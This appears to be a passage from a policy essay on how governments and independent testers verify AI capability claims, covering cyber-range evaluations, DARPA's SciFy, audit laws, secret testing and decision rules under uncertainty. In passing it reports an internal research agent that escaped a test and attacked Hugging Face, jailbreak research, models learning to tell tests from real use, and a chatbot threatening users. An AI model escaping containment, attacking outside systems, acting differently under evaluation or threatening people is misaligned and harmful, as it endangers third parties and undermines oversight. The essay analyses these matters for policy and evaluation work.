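The setup error is one of the most important items on the list. The models started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold, though they still had no passwords. A reader who didn't know this would take the result as evidence that the model can carry out the whole attack, including gaining that foothold. The next version of the network will have separate tests for starting with and without the foothold.

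Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate on this network as low as about 74%. The test used only this one network, so it is weak evidence about company networks in general. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are also weak evidence, because the institute accepts that the model might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts. In July the institute had warned that lower-budget tests can understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

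In this case the model was cheap to run, at about $2,000 for twelve runs at the median price. Most of the effort went into the network, which took five months to design, build and secure. Two models solved it the first time the institute used it. Headlines about a five-hour break-in referred to the fastest run, which cost $50 and took a third of the median time.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) doesn't show how the institute would handle a conflict with a developer, because OpenAI had already given both Astra models its highest rating for cyber risk, "Critical", and the institute's results supported that rating. A better test of the institute's independence would be a case where it found a danger that the company denied. According to the report, the institute has no comparable results from other companies yet, but it expects to test their models.

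### Judging claims that nobody can test yet

Testers sometimes can't access a system because it belongs to a rival country or does not exist yet. In late 2022, for example, Chinese researchers claimed that the basic quantum computers of the day could in principle break common encryption. Some experts doubted the claim, but it still raised fears that China had overtaken the United States. The Pentagon's DARPA now funds a programme called SciFy (Scientific Feasibility) to assess such claims quickly with AI, according to Scientific American's *DARPA’s AI is built to call BS on wild weapons claims*.

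One team's software breaks a claim into parts that it can check. For example, if a country claims to have made self-repairing armour, the material has to stay solid in both jungle and tundra. The claim is infeasible if the scientific literature or a simulation shows that the material would melt on a tropical day. Another team's system, Farscape, uses AI agents to collect evidence, ranks the evidence by importance and combines the agents' conclusions into a rating.

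DARPA is testing the teams in three rounds, on materials science, AI and quantum computing. In the first, the teams' software had 48 hours to assess a set of claims, including one that certain fluorine additives let a lithium-ion battery run at up to 10 volts. DARPA then compared the software's ratings and reasoning with those of human experts. All the teams reached "moderate" agreement, which was DARPA's goal. Clayton Kerce, who works on Farscape, recalled that the experts changed their assessment 19% of the time after seeing the AI's analysis, but DARPA was still compiling the official figures.

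Agreement with experts is a weak measure because the experts may be wrong. When they change their minds, they may have learned something, or an articulate model may have misled them. DARPA could tell which by using claims that later experiments have settled, although the model's training data may include the results. Claims that haven't been settled yet avoid this problem, but the answers may take years to arrive.

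A system that relies on published research will probably be best at catching claims that contradict known science and worst at recognising a real breakthrough. This is a serious weakness for an agency whose job is to prevent surprise. SciFy could still help an official who has fifty alarming claims and money to investigate only five, provided nobody treats a low rating as proof that a claim is false.

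### Paying other people to check

Governments already spend heavily on AI research, but their programmes for checking AI are much smaller. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* describes a record £1.6 billion for AI over four years from UKRI, the national research funder. The UK institute's Challenge Fund has £5 million and offers up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, which is enough for 25 projects of the maximum size. If UKRI reserved 2% of its £1.6 billion for replication, it could fund 40 projects of that size every year.

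A grant of £200,000 would pay for a careful rerun of many benchmark results, but not for a large trial with people. A repeat of the biology laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues would need about 620 participants to detect a doubling of the odds of success. If each used all 39 four-hour sessions, they would spend almost 97,000 hours in the laboratory. Paying them £12 an hour would cost nearly £1.2 million, before staff and materials.

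Investigations of AI agents also cost a lot in model credits. METR received $400,000 in credits from OpenAI for its study of the Hugging Face attack. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, notes that the investigators used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. A public fund that bought credits would remove the financial tie and let investigators choose a different company's model.

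In January 2023 a US federal task force estimated that a National AI Research Resource for university researchers would cost $2.6 billion over six years, mostly for computing and data. A pilot began a year later. Researchers could use the resource's computers to test models with public weights, but they would still need a developer's permission to study a closed model without its safeguards. Funding for computing therefore helps most when developers also agree to give researchers access, and a government can negotiate that more easily than a single university can.

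Test development needs steady funding because good tests become less useful over time. A one-off grant for something like Zero Energy would have paid for only one round of results. Taylor reports that Harmonic, an AI company, and the American Institute of Mathematics are developing an openly published benchmark whose answers a computer can formally verify. Formal verification makes grading easy and reliable, but publishing the questions exposes them to contamination, so somebody will have to keep writing new ones.

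Governments can also set conditions when they buy AI products. Taylor calls federal purchasing the fastest lever, and suggests that agencies require suppliers to state which properties of a system they checked, by what method and with what uncertainty. NIST has run a similar programme for encryption products since 1995, but it has had waiting times of a year or more, which would be too long for AI models that developers replace every few months. Requiring suppliers to disclose existing evidence would be quicker than making them wait for official approval.

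### What the law requires

Companies can decline a government contract, but not a legal duty. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Providers of the riskiest models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents |
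| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force | Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | Signed July 2026, audits from 2028 | Major frontier developers must have an independent audit every year |
| California's SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026, criteria due by 1 January 2028 | The state must set criteria for approving independent verifiers |
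| California's AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026, register due by 1 January 2029 | Only registered auditors may carry out certain AI audits |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. The Next Web reported in August that it can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 of the AI Act also lets it demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to test it. Stan reports that Europe appointed 60 such experts in June. The UK institute has more experience testing models but no comparable right to access them.

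The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still show by other means that they comply. Signatories with high-risk models send the Commission's AI Office a report on each one. They also have to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They need to publish only a summary, and only if it would help to assess or reduce the risk.

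The Act also does not cover research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal research model. But this exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, and lawyers could argue either way about whether it covers an agent that escapes from a test into somebody else's computers. The Commission may soon have to take a position. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month.

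Illinois will require major frontier developers to undergo yearly audits, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). California's SB 813 is much weaker than many descriptions of it suggest. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires only that a state agency publish its criteria and procedures by January 2028. The agency could approve the first verifier later, although Stan reported that the state must certify verifiers by that date. The law also states explicitly that no developer has to hire a verifier.

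Earlier versions of SB 813 offered developers more legal protection. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that judges would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. Legislators also dropped a planned state commission on AI safety. The software trade group BSA welcomed that change but still considered a separate Californian scheme premature.

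The Illinois and California laws may complement each other. Illinois creates demand for auditors from 2028, and by then California should have published criteria for who is competent and independent enough to be one. California's verifiers may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but may not accept payment that depends on the result.

### Testing in secret

The US federal government has moved towards closer control of AI models, with less public evidence. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Taylor explains that it uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to define which models are covered. In July, Constantin (2026) wrote in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing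 the tests* that new testing standards were due by 1 August.

The government had meanwhile shown it could act without a licensing law. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare concluded that this amounted to a licensing system in practice. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework.

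Secret tests can protect the public. Officials may find a dangerous ability before a model's release, and they can use intelligence that no university has about real attackers. Publishing the full test could show an attacker which methods work, or let a developer train its model to pass.

But outsiders learn very little from a government decision if they don't know the reasons for it. With invented numbers, suppose that one new model in ten is dangerous, and that officials delay 90% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. The chance that a delayed model is dangerous is then

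0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045) ≈ 67%

Now suppose that officials also delay models for other reasons, such as a quarrel with the developer, so that they hold back 30% of the safe ones. The chance falls to

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27) = 25%

People who can't see the criteria, including foreign governments, can't tell which of these situations they are in. A foreign government may read a delay as proof that the United States has a powerful new weapon. Secret testing also prevents other scientists from finding mistakes in the test, so a fault such as the extra access in Zero Energy could go unnoticed outside the agency for years.

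Taylor argues that governments don't need this much secrecy, because the algorithms that protect federal systems are public and people trust them for that reason. The comparison works only in part, because a good encryption algorithm stays secure after publication as long as each user's key is secret, whereas a benchmark loses much of its value once developers have the questions. Governments could still apply the same principle by publishing the method, the threshold, the number of runs and the score, while keeping the questions and any working attacks secret. The UK institute came close to this in December, and its report does not seem to have helped attackers much.

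### Objections to a larger government role

Politicians can tell a public institute what to look for. The minister who renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute wrote in a statement on the UK Parliament website that its work doesn't centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. Governments may set priorities, but an institute that studies only hacking and weapons will leave other capability claims unchecked. Ministers can also exaggerate a finding, as the US Commerce Secretary arguably did with CAISI's results on DeepSeek. Official statisticians have long had this problem, and British rules stop ministers from seeing most official statistics more than 24 hours before publication. AI testers have to warn officials and companies about dangerous flaws much earlier than that, but they could still set the publication date in advance and release their report separately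 from any political comment.

Companies may gain influence too. A tester that needs a company's goodwill to see its next model has a reason to criticise the current one less. A legal right of access, as in Europe, reduces this problem, though regulators still depend on a few experts who often come from the industry. SB 813 requires the state to include engineers from competing AI companies in its working groups. These engineers know how the systems work, but they could also push for criteria that their employers already meet. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both Californian laws and called for mandatory national requirements. OpenAI may sincerely want regulation, but supporting SB 813 doesn't commit a company to anything.

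Audits could also end up checking only paperwork. California defines these audits as assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could confirm that a company held every meeting and filed every form without finding out whether its model can help someone build a weapon. SB 813 also requires verifiers to report each year on their methods and funding, but not on what they found. Legislators could make such audits more useful by requiring auditors to rerun a random sample of the company's tests and publish the results, which would provide new evidence about the model as well as the company's files.

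The cost to small developers is a stronger objection to some rules than to others. The cheapest audit that *Frontier AI Auditing* describes costs $300,000 to $600,000. A start-up with annual revenue of $2 million would spend up to 30% of it on that audit. But California's framework law applies its heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They would spend at most 0.12% of revenue on the same audit. BSA's fear of many conflicting state schemes is harder to dismiss. SB 813 partly addresses it by requiring the state, where practicable, to accept audits done for similar requirements elsewhere.

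Exempting small developers also has a drawback, because a model that is cheap to train can still be capable. European law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek's V3, the base for R1, took about a third of that. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria that include its benchmark results, but someone first has to run tests good enough to show that the model deserves attention.

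## Deciding while a claim is still disputed

Officials often have to decide before anyone has run a good test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may lock in measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies face this dilemma too. In 2025 several of them released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Nobody had shown that the danger was real, but the companies could remove the safeguards later if they proved unnecessary.

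### A procedure in six steps

1. *Write down the claim and the decision that depends on it.* Restricting a model achieves little if models already on sale are just as helpful to attackers, so the claim should include a comparison with them.
2. *Grade the evidence.* The official should record how good each piece is and which way it points, and keep those two judgements separate.
3. *Find out what the experts disagree about.* They may disagree about what the system can do, what the words mean, or how bad each mistake would be. A test of the system can settle only the first of these.
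4. *Order the quickest test that could change the decision.* If the official would do the same thing whatever the result, there is no reason to wait for it.
5. *Take reversible steps first.* A government can lift a temporary limit on access within days, but it can't recall a model whose weights are public.
6. *Set a date for review.* The official should name who will do the review and what they will look at. The measure should lapse if nobody renews it.

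*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for the second step that others can copy. Three of the researchers separately rated each study on its construct, content and external validity, which are three of the five kinds that Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish. They settled disagreements by majority vote. If a study was insufficient on any of these three kinds of validity, they called its evidence "speculative". Otherwise they called the property "weakly" or "highly" plausible or implausible, depending on the direction and quality of the evidence.

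Uuk and colleagues applied this to 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, and rated the overall case "weakly plausible". This rating describes the evidence and is not a probability. For the most dangerous properties, running a realistic experiment might be irresponsible, so the evidence could stay weak even if the danger were real. Uuk and colleagues therefore treat weak evidence as a reason to look for more.

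Grades also go out of date. Based on studies of models released up to mid-2025, Uuk and colleagues judged it "weakly implausible" that models have situational awareness, which includes the ability to recognise a test. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues were reporting that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use. An official should write the date and the models tested next to every grade.

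### Whether to act or wait for a test

Suppose an official thinks there is a 25% chance that a claim is true, the belief that a company's announcement produced in the earlier example. Acting on a false claim would cost 10 units and ignoring a true one would cost 30. The right decision costs nothing. The expected losses are

acting now: 0.75 × 10 = 7.5

ignoring the claim: 0.25 × 30 = 7.5

The two are equal because 25% is exactly the point at which acting becomes worthwhile. In general, an official should act when

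belief > cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of ignoring a true claim)

which here is 10/(10 + 30) = 25%.

Now suppose that the official can order the independent test from the same example, which passes 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones. The official will act after a pass and ignore the claim after a fail, so only two kinds of mistake remain:

a true claim fails: 0.25 × 0.10 × 30 = 0.75

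a false claim passes: 0.75 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.375

The test lowers the expected loss from 7.5 to 1.125 units, a reduction of 6.375, so waiting is worthwhile if the delay adds less loss than that. Decision theorists call this reduction the value of information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that it is an upper limit, because someone who misreads the result will gain less.

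A weaker test is worth a shorter wait:

| Test | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Expected loss | Waiting pays if delay costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good independent test | 90% | 5% | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| Test the company chose | 90% | 50% | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Test little better than guessing | 60% | 50% | 6.75 | 0.75 |

If delay causes a loss of 4 units, the official should wait for the first test but not for the other two. Officials shouldn't assume they will get the first kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that evaluation results are hard to compare across models and over time, which makes them an unstable basis for decisions.

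A fast-moving threat can also make waiting for a test the wrong choice. Suppose that each week of delay adds 10 units of damage if the claim is true and none if it is false. The expected damage from delay is then 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 units a week, so waiting for the good test is worthwhile only if it arrives within about two and a half weeks. A four-week wait would add 10 units of expected damage, more than even a perfect test could save.

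The official may also be able to impose a temporary restriction while waiting for the test. Suppose the restriction causes a loss of 2 units over the four weeks and prevents 80% of the added damage. The loss from waiting is then 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 units, and the total expected loss is 4 + 1.1 = 5.1 units. This is less than the expected loss from either acting permanently or ignoring the claim, so the official should impose the restriction and order the test.

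Sometimes even a good test can't change the decision. An official who starts out 80% confident that the claim is true would still be about 30% confident after a failed test, which is above the threshold for acting. With these costs, the test can change the decision only for people who start between about 2% and 76%.

Few officials could defend a figure as exact as 25%. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) suggests stating a range of probabilities instead. If the range is 15% to 40%, the official should ignore the claim at 15% and act on it at 40%. The good test saves at least 3.6 units at every probability in that range. If the loss from delay is smaller than that, the official can be fairly confident about waiting, even without knowing which decision would be right today.

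### The order against two Anthropic models

One such choice was the export-control order that made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, three days after releasing them. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models and followed research on a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

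Parts of the response fit the procedure. The order was fast and reversible, and access returned in stages after about two and a half weeks of negotiation. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies got Mythos 5 back first, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Government testers at CAISI also examined the new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, called them "extraordinarily strong", as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports. A staged return can produce evidence as well as limit harm, which is why *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends gradual deployment.

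The claim behind the order was much less clear. The government did not publish the order (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026), so outsiders could not tell what finding would end the restriction. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it and said the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The head of a cybersecurity company who had seen the jailbreak research told Fortune (2026) that it was not geared toward offensive purposes.

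Anthropic (2026) then ran the sort of quick test that could have changed the decision. The research included a demonstration of exploiting one software flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to other models, and every model it tried succeeded, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 because of this demonstration did little to stop attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and the government may have had other evidence. But CAISI could have repeated the comparison with publicly available models and published the result without describing the jailbreak.

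### The dispute over evidence and policy

Researchers disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it regulates AI. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen co-authors argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that such standards can be used to delay regulation. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies held off regulation for years by insisting that the science was too uncertain.

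Casper and colleagues also argue that the available evidence is skewed. Developers decide what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure, and others occur without warning. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the 1986 disaster. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, since a craft with a one-in-four chance of failing on each flight would survive nine flights about 7.5% of the time.

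By the threshold formula, an official who won't act below 95% certainty is behaving as if acting wrongly were 19 times as harmful as ignoring a real danger. That standard might be reasonable for a permanent ban on a useful technology, but it is much too strict for a rule that makes companies report incidents. If such a rule does 0.5 units of harm when the claim is false and 5 units of good when it is true, it is worth adopting whenever the official thinks the claim's probability of being true is above 0.5/5.5, or about 9%.

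Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which limit how they do it. Poor evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce evidence. The paper lists 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By its count, the only one that Britain and the United States had fully adopted as of February 2025 was a public AI institute.

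Bommasani and nineteen co-authors came close to this position later in 2025. They wanted policy to be based on evidence and to help produce evidence faster, and they acknowledged that industries had used scientific uncertainty to justify inaction. They recommended testing before release, more public disclosure, monitoring after release, and legal protection for outside researchers, all of which overlap with the 15 measures. They also listed their ties to AI companies. Casper and colleagues had criticised the 2024 article because five of its authors had not disclosed such ties.

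Both groups therefore want governments to start collecting evidence now, but they differ in emphasis. Bommasani's group focuses on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines, and warns against relying only on training cost or computing power to decide who must comply. Casper and colleagues defend such cut-offs for process rules, arguing that the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork. That is a fair description of registration, but it understates the burden of independent risk assessments, since even a basic outside audit can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

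Developers may also control less of the evidence than critics charge. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. However, the study counted citations and did not measure influence, and it could not cover private meetings or test results that companies never released.

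### Plans fixed in advance

Governments can settle part of the argument before a disputed claim appears. In an if-then commitment, a government or company decides in advance what measure it will take if a test gives a certain result. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does. Without such plans, a government is likely to intervene company by company and without clear rules. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes this approach as the Trump administration's "shadow AI policy".

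The trigger has to specify the test, including the number of attempts, as well as the score. Suppose a government will restrict any model that takes over a test network in at least 3 of 10 attempts. It wants to restrict models with a true success rate of 40% but not those with a rate of 20%. By chance, this trigger would restrict 32% of the weaker models and miss 17% of the stronger ones. Requiring 15 successes in 50 attempts keeps the threshold at 30% but cuts these errors to about 6% and 5%.

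Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, describe other problems with thresholds. Developers' published thresholds differ substantially, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. Commercial pressure also gives companies a reason to weaken their commitments. Since February 2026, for example, Anthropic's policy has made any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals. A government could avoid some of these problems by setting its own thresholds and running the tests itself.

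Thresholds for national security should also be based on the right abilities. At a roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), participants preferred signposts such as the ability to automate research or work alone for long periods, rather than scores on academic tests.

But a threshold works only for a danger that somebody foresaw. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the planners preparing for it did not anticipate that people without symptoms could spread Covid-19. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend planning for abilities that a government would need in many possible futures, such as being able to cut off a model's computing power.

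Planners first collect scenarios that differ as much as possible, without trying to pick the most likely. Mengesha and colleagues use four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each class they vary three features, such as whether anyone intends the harm. Planners then ask of each capability whether it would help in each scenario, whether officials could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, and what damage using it might do. Finally, the government chooses a decision rule. A "no-regret" rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring, while a worst-case rule favours those that nothing could replace in the most severe scenarios.

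In a pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ranking rules. The main exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis, under which containing a deployed model ranked first. The researchers judged that governments would have to prepare all but one of the capabilities in advance. But they did the ratings themselves, covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and rated each at most twice, so the ranking only illustrates the method.

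The method also doesn't determine when a government should act, so it complements thresholds but can't replace them. Governments can apply one of its results now, at little expense, by naming a lead agency for each kind of AI crisis. That agency would then know, before the next disputed claim, that it is responsible for finding testers and calling the company.

### Consulting experts who disagree

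Suppose an official will act if the chance that a claim is true is above 25%, and five experts put that chance at 10%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 80%. The average is 27%, which is above the threshold, but the median is 15%, which is below it. The decision would depend on which formula the official used, so the official should first find out what the fifth expert knows. If that expert has read the developer's confidential test logs, the estimate may deserve more weight than the other four combined. If the expert is relying only on the company's announcement, the official has already counted that evidence.

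The official can ask each expert to answer separately and in writing before they meet. Each should give a range, the main reason for it, the source of the evidence, any financial ties, and a result that would change their mind. Mengesha and colleagues advise asking for reasons before scores, so that people don't pick a number and then defend it. Separate answers can still share an error. For example, Uuk and colleagues' three raters scored the studies independently but may have seen the same AI-generated assessments.

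The official should weigh each expert's opinion by the expert's record on similar questions, access to the evidence, and independence from the other experts. An employee of the developer may have a financial interest and also the best information, so the official should check their claims rather than discard them. The official should also listen to someone who can't name any result that would change their mind, but need not order a test to satisfy them.

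Experts can also agree about the evidence and still give opposite advice. Suppose two experts both put the chance that a claim is true at 25%. One thinks that acting on a false claim would do 10 units of harm and ignoring a true one would do 90, and so would act if the chance were above 10%. The other thinks either mistake would do 30 units of harm, and so would act only if the chance were above 50%. Another test of the model would not settle how to weigh the two mistakes. Ministers or legislators should decide that, because knowing a lot about AI doesn't entitle anyone to choose how much risk the public bears.

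Bommasani has proposed that NeurIPS lead efforts to form a scientific consensus on AI policy. Officials would then not have to assemble a new panel for every dispute. But a consensus statement can hide the view of the one person with better information, so it should include the dissenters' reasons and predictions. At the review date, officials can compare those predictions with the new evidence and adjust how much weight they give each expert.
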